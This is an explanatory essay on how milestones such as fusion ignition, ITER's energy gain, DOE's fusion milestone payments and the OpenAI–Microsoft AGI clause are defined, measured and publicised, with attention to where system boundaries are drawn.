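Mark Herrmann, NIF's director at the time of the shot, had warned in August 2021 that nobody knew how much the yield would vary. Alpha heating causes more fusion and more fusion causes more alpha heating, so a small difference at the start can become a large one at the end. Hurricane and some of his colleagues wanted to fire the same design again. According to Cartlidge, the managers were less keen, and opinions among the roughly 100 scientists on the programme varied widely. A management team of about ten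 decided on three more shots. Herrmann gave limited resources as the reason, along with the small number of targets left from the same batch. (A single capsule took six months to grow.)

The number of repeats is unclear. Herrmann counted three and Hurricane four, while Abu-Shawareb and colleagues describe a series of five similar implosions. They agree more closely on the outcome. Hurricane reported yields from less than a fifth of the August figure to about half of it, giving target gains from under 0.15 to about 0.35. The laboratory then paused its pursuit of breakeven to investigate why the yields varied so much.

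The main suspected causes were tiny voids and pits in the diamond, which grow during the implosion and let carbon into the hot spot. Carbon radiates energy away much faster than hydrogen does, so it cools the fuel. Hurricane compared making the capsules to baking bread, which can turn out differently even with the same recipe. Uneven laser beams and capsule walls also hurt performance by making the implosion lopsided.

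Critics of NIF took the failures as further evidence that it was a poor test bed for fusion energy. They were right that a power station could not run on shots like these. But the failures did not invalidate the August result, and they were consistent with the design being on the edge of ignition, where small flaws have large effects. That explanation needs some caution because it could excuse almost any failure, but it became more convincing when a design change made the shots less sensitive to flaws.

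Hurricane said the repeats were still very good experiments and satisfied some formulations of the Lawson criterion. He told Cartlidge that the difference was "not as binary as people have been portraying". This is a fair point about the physics, but it weakens the case for his physical definition of ignition. Unlike the August shot, which satisfied all nine formulations, the repeats satisfied only some, so physicists would have to agree on a formula before they could use his definition to decide whether the repeats had ignited.

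The shots also undermined the reasoning behind the energy definition. The 1997 committee had expected a target's gain to be either low or high, but NIF's shots produced intermediate gains, such as 0.15, 0.35 and 0.7. In that range, whether the machine had succeeded depended on whether the threshold was 0.3 or 1.

### 5 December 2022

The team changed the design to better tolerate bad capsules. They made the diamond shell about 7% thicker and, after fitting new shields to protect the optics, raised the laser energy by about 8%. The first test, in September 2022, produced a flattened hot spot and only 1.2 megajoules. They then adjusted the balance between the beams to make the implosion rounder. Before the next shot, a statistical model trained on earlier NIF results predicted an average yield of about 2.5 megajoules and a chance of ignition 14 times higher than for the August 2021 design.

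On 5 December, 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a target gain of 1.5. Anyone can check the yield from the neutron count. The team measured 1.12 × 10<sup>18</sup> neutrons, each from a reaction that releases 17.6 million electronvolts, for a total of 3.16 megajoules. They counted the neutrons with several kinds of instrument, and the X-rays from the reheated hohlraum gave a consistent figure. *Observations and properties of the first laboratory fusion experiment*, a companion paper, reports a gain of 1.5 ± 0.1, which is above the threshold of 1 by five times the uncertainty.

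The capsule may have helped, since it had 70 pits on its surface, compared with 269 on the August 2021 capsule. But it also had more than 400 specks of a tungsten compound inside the diamond, compared with 15, which alone would have led the team to expect a worse shot.

The energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, announced the result on 13 December 2022, before any journal had reviewed it. Herrmann told Physics Today that he would have preferred to publish first but was sure the news would leak (*National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, 2022). In his slides from the following April, *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility* (2023), an asterisk beside the claim that NIF passed the threshold for ignition leads to a note citing the Academy's 1997 definition. Kritcher, who led the design of the shot, states in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments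 at the NIF* (2023) that the shot met all definitions of ignition in use at NIF.

### Later shots

The laboratory was quieter about its second success. After the Financial Times reported it in August 2023, the laboratory confirmed only that the 30 July shot had beaten the December yield. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time* (2023) attributes the yield figure of 3.88 megajoules to unnamed sources. Several more successful shots followed.

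| Date | Laser light (megajoules) | Fusion yield (megajoules) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | about 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

Wurzel and Hsu count eight shots with a gain above 1 by May 2025. At least two more followed. In June, a team led by Los Alamos got 2.4 megajoules from a hohlraum with windows in its sides (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025)). A weapons experiment in October yielded 3.6 megajoules.

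The April 2025 record still stood in spring 2026. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, rounds its gain to 4.2 and credits a new way of spreading the tungsten through the diamond, which seems to make the implosion more forgiving. Since then, damage to the optics has led the laboratory to cap the laser at 1.9 megajoules while it repairs the worst beamlines. The NNSA, which oversees the laboratory, has approved an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules (NNSA, 2026). The upgrade should start operating in 2032 if it is funded, and the designers hope for yields above 30 megajoules.

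The results of the two best-known shots have been peer reviewed. Three papers on the August 2021 shot appeared a year later. The main papers on the December 2022 shot came out in February 2024, and one of them also mentions, without details, that two repeats in 2023 had gains of 1.9 and 1. When Wurzel and Hsu finished their survey in August 2025, no journal had published the details of the other seven shots above breakeven. A review in *Physics of Plasmas* has since covered yields up to the 5.2 megajoules of 2024 (AIP, *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments*, 2026). The figures for the 8.6-megajoule record come from the laboratory's own annual report (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026) and Brunton's slides.

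### One shot, many shots and an old threshold

The December 2022 shot was enough to prove that breakeven is possible. The advance prediction suggested that the designers also understood why the shot worked. But a single correct forecast could be luck, especially from a model that its makers were using this way for the first time.

Only repeated shots could show how dependable the machine is. The shots of February and April 2025 used the same target design, but the second released 70% more energy, which the laboratory attributes to a better target and better laser delivery. The yield still varies widely, though both shots had a gain well above 1. Dependability matters for NIF's main job. In October 2025 the laboratory exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a burning capsule, and such a test is hard to plan if the capsule might give a fifth of the expected dose. A success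 rate would be more useful here than a list of successes, but it would need careful interpretation because in early 2023 the team deliberately fired poor capsules to study how they fail.

The threshold of 1 settled the official argument because the committee had fixed it 25 years earlier, before anyone could know which shots would land near it, and because checking it took only two energy measurements. Once a shot passed it, the managers could declare ignition without adopting Hurricane's definition, and he could keep it. A pass mark for general AI could work the same way if outsiders set it long before any system came close. They might also face the same problem as the committee, which used one word for both an easy measurement and a deeper change, expecting the two to arrive together. Separate names would have avoided much of the trouble.

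Physicists still give different dates for NIF's first ignition. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) reports that NIF met the Lawson criterion for ignition in August 2021 and exceeded a target gain of 1 in December 2022, and Wurzel and Hsu make the same distinction. Osolin (2024), writing for the laboratory in *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*, calls the December shot the first ignition. That article also counts the shot of 8 October 2023 as the third ignition, which excludes the repeat a month earlier that had a gain of about 1, although its fuel had presumably burned in much the same way. The National Research Council's 2013 assessment set a stricter physical standard, a full burn, in which fusion spreads through all the compressed fuel. It held that showing this would take a gain of at least 10, and no shot has reached half of that.

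## ITER and the question of which energy counts

Livermore's gain of 1.5 in December 2022 counted only the laser light as input energy. To make that light, the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, nearly a hundred times what the fusion released. The gain of 1.5 is correct for the target, but it doesn't measure the whole facility. For about a decade, officials at ITER, the tokamak under construction in France, gave the public a gain that counted only the energy delivered to the fuel, in words that implied it counted all the energy the facility would use.

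### Four boundaries around ITER

Wall-plug gain is the fusion energy divided by all the electricity a facility draws to create, heat, hold and control the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu consider it a useful measure for today's experiments, none of which generates electricity. They call a wall-plug gain of 1, rather than scientific breakeven, fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight.

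ITER's designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER's *FAQs* gives 2039 as the start of deuterium-tritium operation, so every figure for the machine is a forecast.

The narrowest count covers only the plasma, where 50 megawatts of heat go in and fusion adds 500. A wider count includes the heating equipment, which wastes more than half of its electricity. *ITER Power Values*, by the science writer Steven Krivit (2018), reproduces a web page by the Japanese JT-60 group that gives the equipment's efficiency as about 40%, so 50 megawatts of heat would take about 125 megawatts of electricity. Mark Henderson, a physicist at ITER, put the electricity needed at 150 megawatts in WHYY's radio report *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step*.

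The third boundary encloses the whole plant, including the refrigerators for the superconducting magnets and the water and vacuum pumps. The JT-60 group estimates that the plant will draw about 200 megawatts during a pulse. Krivit's figure is 300 megawatts, which he got from three fusion physicists and later found in the record of a 2001 German parliamentary hearing. At the outermost boundary, the output is electricity for sale, so the heat has to pass through a turbine, which loses at least 60% of it. ITER will not have a turbine to power a grid, but the last row of the table is calculated as if it did.

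| Boundary | Goes in (megawatts) | Comes out (megawatts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma (scientific gain) | 50, heat | 500, heat | 10 |
| Heating equipment | 125–150, electricity | 500, heat | 3.3–4 |
| Whole plant (wall-plug gain) | 200–300, electricity | 500, heat | 1.7–2.5 |
| Whole plant with a turbine | 200–300, electricity | 170–200, electricity | 0.6–1 |

Estimates of the last row differ. In a 2020 letter to Physics Today, Wallace Manheimer assumed that a third of the 500 megawatts would become electricity, subtracted 150 for the heating, and had about 20 left over. Krivit (2023), in *ITER’s net loss*, replied that Manheimer had left out the rest of the plant, which needs at least another 150, and that a reactor of this design would lose 80 megawatts "at best". The figures in Krivit's letter give a loss of 130 (170 − 150 − 150), and he does not show how he got 80. One way to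 get it is to include the 50 megawatts of heating that also leave the plasma, convert all 550 megawatts at 40%, and subtract 300.

The JT-60 group gets a balance of zero when it includes the extra heat from nuclear reactions in the materials around the plasma, which raises the total by about a fifth. On its page, the group calls this result "Not very useful, but the minimum required for a convincing proof of principle." Henderson also gets zero, but only because he counts nothing except the heating. He calls this an engineering gain of "about one", meaning that as much electricity comes out as goes in. Wurzel and Hsu define engineering gain by the electricity left over for the grid, so the same plant would score zero by their definition.

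None of these estimates gives ITER a useful amount of electricity to sell. Krivit goes further and writes that its designers never meant it to produce net thermal power for the whole reactor. But by his own figures, it should release 500 megawatts of heat while it uses 300 megawatts of electricity. That is a wall-plug gain of 1.7, which would pass Wurzel and Hsu's Kitty Hawk test. He has good reason to discount the heat, because electricity is worth more than the same amount of heat. His conclusion then holds only for electricity, however.

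### The accounts of JET and the National Ignition Facility

In 1997, JET reached a peak of 16 megawatts of fusion power for about 0.15 seconds with 25 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.64, according to Physics World's *Fusion energy record smashed by Joint European Torus facility*. (ITER puts the heating at 24 megawatts, which gives a gain of 0.67.) EUROfusion's *How much power is needed to start the reactor* gives JET's total consumption as 700 to 800 megawatts, or 1–2% of the electricity used in the United Kingdom, so its wall-plug gain (fusion power divided by total consumption) was about 0.02.

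Krivit's figure for JET is 1%. He told WHYY that he got it by asking JET's scientists how much electricity the machine would have produced, per unit it consumed, if it had been connected to the grid. At 40% conversion, 16 megawatts of heat would become 6.4 megawatts of electricity, a little under 1% of what JET drew. The 2% figure is also right, but it counts heat instead of electricity.

These ratios compare powers at JET's best moment. Over a whole pulse the ratio is lower, because the magnets draw current before the fusion starts and after it stops. *The JET Magnet Power Supplies and Plasma Control Systems* (Bertolini, Mondino and Noll, 1987) gives the energy needed for a pulse as 10,000 megajoules, with power peaking above 1,000 megawatts, part of which came from two on-site flywheel generators. JET set its record for total fusion energy, 69 megajoules, in a 2023 pulse that had a scientific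 gain of 0.37 by Wurzel and Hsu's figures. If that pulse also took about 10,000 megajoules, its wall-plug gain was about 0.007.

The laboratory puts the National Ignition Facility's electricity use at 300 megajoules per shot. The December 2022 shot released 3.15 megajoules, so its wall-plug gain was 0.01. The laser turned about 0.7% of its electricity into light. The National Academies had put its efficiency at about 0.5%, which would mean a draw of roughly 400 megajoules and a gain of 0.008. Michael Campbell told Physics Today that the gain at the capsule was around 10.

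| Machine | Scientific gain | Wall-plug gain | Electricity out per unit in, with a turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, 1997 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| National Ignition Facility, December 2022 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| ITER, as planned | 10 | 1.7–2.5 | 0.6–1 |

The National Ignition Facility beats JET on scientific gain and loses to it on wall-plug gain, though nobody built either machine to save electricity.

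The announcement of the 2022 shot drew the same complaint as ITER's publicity. Strassler (2022), in *Fusion Confusion*, accused officials of not mentioning the 300 megajoules, and calculated the true net energy as −300 − 2 + 3 = −299 megajoules. TheGOOD figure is −297, because the 2 megajoules of light came out of the 300. WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion ‘net energy gain’ is more hype than breakthrough* (2022) reported that the laboratory had left the 300 megajoules out of its press release and its events.

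The charge about the events is wrong. Rev's *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript* (2022) shows that Mark Herrmann gave the 300-megajoule figure in his opening remarks to the technical panel after the announcement, and added that the designers had wanted a powerful laser, not an efficient one. He mentioned the figure again later when he asked a colleague why anyone should expect this to lead to a power source. But far more people saw a headline about "net energy gain" than heard the panel.

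### "Ten times the power it consumes"

ITER's technical goal was clear from the start. The final design report of July 2001, which Krivit quotes, specifies 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds "with the injection of 50 MW of auxiliary power". A specialist would understand from "injection" that the 50 MW is the power entering the plasma.

The trouble began when officials put this into everyday language. Krivit's *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives* compiles dozens of their statements, with dates and archived copies. In April 2008 Neil Calder, then ITER's spokesman, trained the project's public relations staff from around the world to say that the energy coming out would be "10 times greater than the energy going in". Norbert Holtkamp, the deputy director, told a conference in 2009 that the goal was "at least 10 times more power than we need to operate ITER". The following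 year the project promised on its website that ITER would "deliver ten times the power it consumes". The Korean partner went furthest, describing ITER on its website as a plant that would produce 500 megawatts of electricity.

Krivit had misread the number himself. While checking figures for a book, he learned that JET's published ratio counted only the heat sent into the fuel as input. He then found the same mistake about ITER in the New York Times, Nature and the Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress made it too. At a hearing in 2014, one said that ITER would produce at least ten times the energy it consumes, and a witness from ITER's governing body did not correct him.

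The officials' misstatements look more like a convenient mistake that few people had a reason to fix than like a planned deception. Some officials knew how to describe ITER's goal accurately. Its chief scientist, David Campbell, consistently spoke of a plasma that mostly heats itself and of amplifying fusion power. But Calder told Krivit in 2020 that he had not known he was wrong. Senior staff had advised him that the reactor would consume 50 megawatts. Michel Claessens, a later communications director, told WHYY that people accepted the tenfold claim because it was "a good selling argument", and that correcting it took several years.

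Laban Coblentz, ITER's head of communications when WHYY interviewed him, denied that the project's account of its gain had been vague or incorrect. He doubted that there was any "gigantic public deception or misconception", because people who know of ITER correctly believe that it is meant to show fusion power is feasible. Henderson said people had misinterpreted the number, but agreed that this had hurt fusion. Coblentz may be right that most people have never heard of the number, but his defence is weaker for those who had, including legislators deciding on funds and ITER's own spokesman.

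### What the organisation changed

Krivit wrote to ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, in May 2017 and got no reply. On 6 October he published an article on what he called the power amplification myth, and corrections began within weeks. On 5 November the website's page for journalists still listed ITER's output as 500 megawatts, "or 10 times the amount of energy put in". A day later it listed the input as 50 megawatts "injected into the tokamak via the systems that heat the plasma". More changes followed in 2018, many as small as adding the word "heating" before "power".

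Among the ITER partners, India's agency removed its claim after one letter, while Korea's took five letters and several drafts. The European agency corrected one page in 2018, but its redesigned site of 2020 again called ITER the first fusion device to generate more energy than it consumes. Krivit (2019) lists similar statements by other bodies, since corrected in whole or in part, including the European Commission's phrase "significantly more than required to operate the machine". He is too strict with the UK Atomic Energy Authority's statement, which compared ITER's output with "the amount required to heat the plasma". That wording specifies which energy input is counted, although the phrase "net power" just before it could mislead readers.

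ITER's current answers to common questions are much better. They separate plasma breakeven from engineering breakeven, which covers the whole plant, and they state that ITER will not produce electricity. But the page still wrongly describes the 50 megawatts as "power injected in the systems that heat the plasma", and it makes the same mistake in defining breakeven. Those systems would take in 125 to 150 megawatts and deliver 50. Elsewhere, the page correctly describes the 50 megawatts as "delivered by the heating systems".

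Bigot also counted less of the plant's consumption than he implied. In October 2021 he told a committee of the French Senate that once the compressors and other consumers were included, the ratio would be "between three and five", but the heating equipment alone brings it down to between 3.3 and 4. A press release by ITER (2024) still converts the 500 megawatts of heat into 200 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 200,000 homes. It does not subtract the 200 to 300 megawatts that the plant itself would use, so there would be no electricity left for the homes.

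### The case for stopping at the plasma's edge

Physicists have a serious argument for the narrow boundary, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems sets out at length. The plasma is the hardest and least understood part of a fusion machine. A vacuum isolates it, so engineers can measure what crosses its edge. Other specialists build the lasers, magnets and turbines, and can improve them separately. Wurzel and Hsu also prefer scientific gain for judging how much physics risk remains, because it includes every loss between the vacuum vessel and the fuel but none outside the vessel.

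In a thought experiment, the company compares two lasers, one 1% efficient and the other 100%. The plasma behaves identically in both cases: the laser delivers one unit of light and the fuel releases one unit of fusion energy, a gain of exactly 1. A 40% efficient turbine then converts the resulting two units of heat into 0.8 units of electricity. The 1% laser uses 100 units of electricity, which leaves the plant 99.2 units short, while the 100% laser uses 1 unit and leaves it 0.2 short.

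Wurzel and Hsu's formula for engineering gain covers the cases in between. With a turbine at 40%, a laser of efficiency η and a scientific gain of Q, the electricity left over for each unit drawn is

$$0.4\,\eta\,(Q+1) - 1.$$

Setting this to zero gives the gain at which the plant can just power its own laser.

| Laser efficiency | Electricity per unit of light | Gain needed to power the laser |
|---|---|---|
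| 0.7% (National Ignition Facility) | 146 | about 365 |
| 1% | 100 | 249 |
| 20% | 5 | 11.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 |

Better lasers are a realistic prospect. *LIFE Laser Overview* (Bayramian and Deri, 2011) describes a Livermore design for a power-plant laser that would be about 18% efficient and fire 16 times a second. Tammy Ma, who leads the laboratory's work on fusion energy, told the 2022 panel that newer designs reach around 20%. If such a laser could deliver the same light, the December 2022 shot would have taken about 10 megajoules of electricity instead of 300, for a wall-plug gain of 0.3. The record shot of April 2025 would have reached 0.8. Laser engineering alone would therefore improve wall-plug gain nearly thirtyfold, but the target would still have to improve too.

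JET is an even clearer example. Its wall-plug gain was 0.02, mostly because its magnets had copper coils, which resist the current. If its heaters were only 40% efficient, delivering 25 megawatts of heating took about 60 megawatts of electricity, less than a tenth of the machine's total. Most of the rest went into the magnets. Superconducting coils can hold a plasma with far less electricity, and EUROfusion expects future reactors to draw 200 to 300 megawatts while generating 1,000 to 2,000.

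The company overstates one point when it says that a power plant needs a reasonable plasma gain. Wurzel and Hsu show that a plant could sell power at a gain of 0.5, below breakeven, if it recovered 95% of its output as electricity and returned some of that electricity to the plasma at 90% efficiency. Steam turbines fall far short of 95%, so the claim holds for ordinary plants.

Physicists can measure scientific gain without knowing anything about the heaters, but they need the heaters' efficiency to judge whether a gain of 10 is nearly enough for a power station or far too low. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that scientific gain multiplied by heating efficiency should be at least 10 in a practical one. That means a gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers that are 10% efficient. Henderson estimates that a commercial tokamak would need a gain of 40.

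The narrow boundary is therefore legitimate when the claimant states it. ITER's 2001 goal included it in a single sentence, and Herrmann stated it on stage. A headline that omits the boundary is misleading, because people who read that a machine makes ten times the energy it consumes will reasonably think of a power station. AI developers face a similar choice when they announce that a model solved a problem. They can fairly leave out the people who chose the problem and discarded the failed attempts, as long as they say so.

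## Milestones in contracts: the US fusion programme and the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

ITER's officials could describe its gain loosely for years because no contract payment depended on the number. When money or legal rights depend on a milestone, both sides have a reason to agree on the wording beforehand. The US Department of Energy (DOE) pays a group of fusion companies for reaching agreed milestones. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar arrangement, under which some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI built AGI, but they dropped that condition in April 2026.

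### A programme modelled on cargo flights

DOE (2025) describes its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program as modelled in part on NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services. Under that programme, NASA paid private companies in steps as they developed spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It cost $788 million, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*. The company compares that cost with an annual market of $143 billion, which gives the programme too much credit, because that figure covers the whole American space industry, much of which is older than the programme. NASA's job was also easier than DOE's in that it was clear whether a capsule had reached the space station, and everyone involved already knew that rockets work.

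Congress authorised the fusion programme in 2020. In May 2023, the Department of Energy chose eight companies: Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Focused Energy, Realta Fusion, Thea Energy, Tokamak Energy, Type One Energy, Xcimer Energy and Zap Energy. The department set aside $46 million for their first 18 months. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, reports individual awards of $3 million to $15 million.

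Each company has to pay more than half the cost of its milestones, and some pay much more. DOE (2023) put the federal share of Xcimer's project at $9 million out of $50 million. Congress has authorised up to $415 million for the programme through 2027, which permits the spending but does not fund it. By fiscal year 2024, Congress had provided about $86 million.

### Thirteen months of negotiation

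The companies and DOE did not finish negotiating until June 2024. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) attributes the delay to "protracted negotiations over program metrics". GAO, which interviewed DOE officials and people in the industry, attributes it largely to intellectual property, because the government normally keeps an interest in inventions it helps to pay for. GAO's explanation has better support, though the two sides also had to agree on milestones. Two firms told GAO that the intellectual property terms had kept them from applying.

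Under the compromise, the government gets no rights to an invention until the company has met a milestone that earns a federal payment. In E&E News' *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*, one awardee says that DOE moved towards the companies' position, and that the companies carry the risk because DOE pays them nothing until they show they have met a milestone.

In June 2025, DOE offered $10 million for new companies and $15 million for extra research attached to existing or new awards. In *Additional Topics in Fusion Energy Sciences*, Nehl, King and colleagues told applicants that DOE would not renegotiate the original legal terms this time, only the milestones and payments. DOE could reuse the legal text for any company, but the milestones had to suit each company's technology, because a test designed for a magnet can't be used to judge a laser.

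### How a company earns a payment

A company proposes milestones, and DOE negotiates the criteria and a fixed price for each. The company does the work with its own money and writes a completion report. A panel of experts checks the report against the criteria and approves or rejects it. DOE pays only after an approval, a rule Nehl and colleagues summarize on a slide as "No progress? No payments." The company covers any cost overruns.

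Commonwealth Fusion Systems earned $8 million for meeting a magnet milestone in the US fusion programme. Its tokamak, SPARC, needs 18 large D-shaped magnets around the plasma, and the company tested the production version for a month under the currents, fields and forces it will face in the machine. The reviewers included people who had built high-field magnets. This is a good milestone by the standards of scientific breakeven, because it concerns one object with measurable properties, and one properly run test can show that the object meets its specification.

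The company also received $1.7 million for two easier milestones. One was for work with local communities and on training workers. The other concerned a state licence to handle radioactive material. In 2025 the company said it had been paid for applying for the licence, which it later received. However, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* describes the milestone as approval of the licence. Approval would be the harder test because the state decides whether to grant it. Only someone with the agreement can say which version DOE paid for.

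### What DOE has approved

The table lists the approved milestones that DOE or the companies have described publicly. It is incomplete because the companies keep many milestones confidential. Thea alone has met nine, according to Thea Energy (2026).

| Company | Machine | Physical tests | Designs, models and plans | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | tokamak | full-size magnet | plant design; technology roadmap | licence; community and workforce projects |
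| Focused Energy | laser | focusing of an ion beam | model of a fuel target | |
| Realta Fusion | magnetic mirror | | model of the whole machine | |
| Thea Energy | stellarator | one magnet coil; a set of coils | choice of plasma shapes; plant design | |
| Xcimer Energy | laser | | plant design with roadmap | |
| Zap Energy | pinch | | plant design | |

(A stellarator is a ring-shaped machine like a tokamak, but its magnets produce a twisted field. A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with stronger fields at the ends.)

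Of these 14 milestones, eight are designs, models or plans. Four are physical tests, or three if Thea's two coil tests counted as one milestone. None of the physical tests required fusion. The first milestone that Focused Energy completed was a written report on a target design (World Nuclear News' *Focused Energy completes first milestones on US fusion programme*). A success rate can't be calculated from this list, because companies announce approvals and have little reason to announce rejections.

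At least four of the eight companies had won approval for a plant design by late 2026. Thea was first, in January, with a 200-page report. Zap followed in May with a design for a plant that would produce about 50 megawatts of net electricity per module (Zap Energy's *U.S. Department of Energy Approves Fusion Pilot Plant Preconceptual Design Milestone* (2026)). Xcimer's submission, approved in June, was 724 pages long, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval of Xcimer fusion power plant preconceptual design*. A panel of 14 experts reviewed Commonwealth Fusion Systems' design for a 400-megawatt plant.

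DOE always intended the first 18 months to end with a design on paper. It called this a preconceptual design, which GAO explains as a rougher version of a conceptual design, with greater uncertainties. Reviewing such a design is useful because experienced engineers can spot a wall that would melt, or two components that need the same space, well before construction. But they cannot observe how a plasma will behave in a machine that does not exist. Realta's milestone, for instance, was a model meant to support a scientific gain of at least 5. That is further from a measured gain than JT-60U's "equivalent" 1.25, which was at least based on a real plasma.

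Some companies have claimed more than this kind of review can support. When DOE approved Xcimer's design, the company's chief executive, Conner Galloway, said that the question facing laser fusion "is no longer whether the physics works". The National Ignition Facility has shown that laser fusion can exceed breakeven, but Xcimer plans to use a different kind of laser with only two beams, and its prototype had started operating only a week earlier. Commonwealth Fusion Systems wrote that the assessment "ensures" its plant's major systems are feasible and can work together seamlessly, but a panel can judge only that this is likely.

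### Confidential criteria

DOE has said that companies had to meet quantitative metrics for the milestones it announced in January 2025, but that the metrics are usually the companies' protected information. The contract still works because both parties and the reviewers know the metrics. Outsiders learn only that a company passed, and cannot tell how hard the test was.

This matters because much of the award's value depends on how outsiders interpret it. DOE officials told GAO that the sums were small but that the vetting made investors more confident. By January 2025 the eight companies had raised over $350 million in private money since their selection, more than seven times DOE's initial commitment. DOE says its spending attracted this money. It probably did attract some of it, but fusion companies had raised large sums before the programme existed, and nobody knows how much these eight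 would have raised without it.

Secret criteria also make the reviewers harder to defend. Thea's announcement names one reviewer, Felix Parra-Diaz, a Princeton professor who heads the theory department at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Thea began in 2022 as a spin-out of that laboratory and Princeton University. Nothing suggests that he judged the design unfairly, and stellarator experts with no such connection must be hard to find in so small a field. But if the criteria were public, other physicists could check the verdict without trusting the panel.

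DOE planned two further periods, of 18 and 24 months, and expected the companies to build large experiments or demonstrate critical components in the first. In October 2026, Xcimer announced an agreement for up to $30.5 million, more than three times its first award. DOE will again pay as the company meets its milestones. World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026) lists full-scale testing of subsystems among the company's next steps. If those tests go badly, DOE can stop paying. An overly generous verdict on a design therefore costs the government a few million dollars without committing it to build the plant.

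### The clause that ended Microsoft's rights

OpenAI and Microsoft tied much more to a single milestone. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it needed money for computing and would raise some of it by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would lapse, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had done so. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording through the companies' announcements.

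The clause was meant to protect the commitment in OpenAI's charter to make AGI benefit all of humanity, which would be difficult if one investor already had the commercial rights. But it let OpenAI cancel Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI, and the only definition OpenAI had published was the charter's "most economically valuable work". Willison remarks that a contract like this needs "something a little more concrete".

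In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to a passage of the report that Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an undisclosed agreement in 2023 on what would count as AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, which came to about $100 billion.

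### What a profit test measures

The $100 billion threshold makes sense as protection for an investor. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the clause could have cut Microsoft off before it reached that cap. Under the threshold, OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems could at least earn the investors their full return.

Profit is also much easier to check than general ability. Accountants measure it every year by rules that existed long before OpenAI, and an auditor can examine the books. The parties fixed a numerical threshold in advance. In these respects, the test resembles scientific breakeven.

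However, the profit threshold is a poor proxy for general AI. If OpenAI sold a programming tool to 50 million people and made $500 a year in profit on each of them, it would earn $25 billion a year and pass the threshold in four years with a system that could do only one kind of job. OpenAI could also miss the threshold with a system able to do nearly any job. If five competitors released equally good systems in the same month, competition could push the price down to the cost of running them, leaving hardly any profit. And because the threshold counts total profit over time, a mediocre product that earned $5 billion a year would pass after 20 years without improving.

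Profit also depends on where the system boundary is drawn, and moving the boundary can change the result as much as it did for ITER. An AI company might sell $60 billion of services in a year, spend $20 billion running its models and spend another $45 billion training the next one. The company loses $5 billion if the training counts as a cost of that year's business, but makes $40 billion if it counts as an investment in later years.

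The reported wording is also hard to verify because it refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Auditors can verify a system's past earnings but not a forecast of what it could earn. On the day it finished training a model, OpenAI might have argued that the model would eventually make $100 billion, and Microsoft might have disagreed. Only a stricter test, based on profits already earned, would be verifiable, but its result would not be known until years after OpenAI had built the system.

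### An independent panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would now verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft, although the payments would be spread over a longer period. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Because OpenAI stood to gain from both changes, requiring independent verification removed an obvious conflict of interest.

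In the announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or say who would choose them. They also did not say what criteria the panel would apply, what evidence it would examine, how many members would have to agree, or whether it would publish its reasons. On 27 February 2026 they said in a joint statement that they had changed neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. The contract therefore did contain a definition, but the passage that Willison quotes does not include it or show whether it was still the $100 billion test.

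Put to the five questions from the beginning, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| Question | DOE's fusion milestones | AGI, verified by the panel | The reported profit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What quantity? | differs by milestone, such as a magnet's performance | the announcement gives none | profit that OpenAI's systems could generate |
| What system boundary? | one component, model or plant design | the announcement gives none | depends on which costs count |
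| What threshold, and when fixed? | fixed before the work, usually confidential | in the contract, if anywhere | about $100 billion, fixed by 2023 |
| Who measures? | the company tests; experts review its report | OpenAI declares; experts verify | auditors for past profit, forecasters for future profit |
| Is one success enough? | yes, for that payment | apparently, since one verification would end the rights | yes, once the total passes the threshold |

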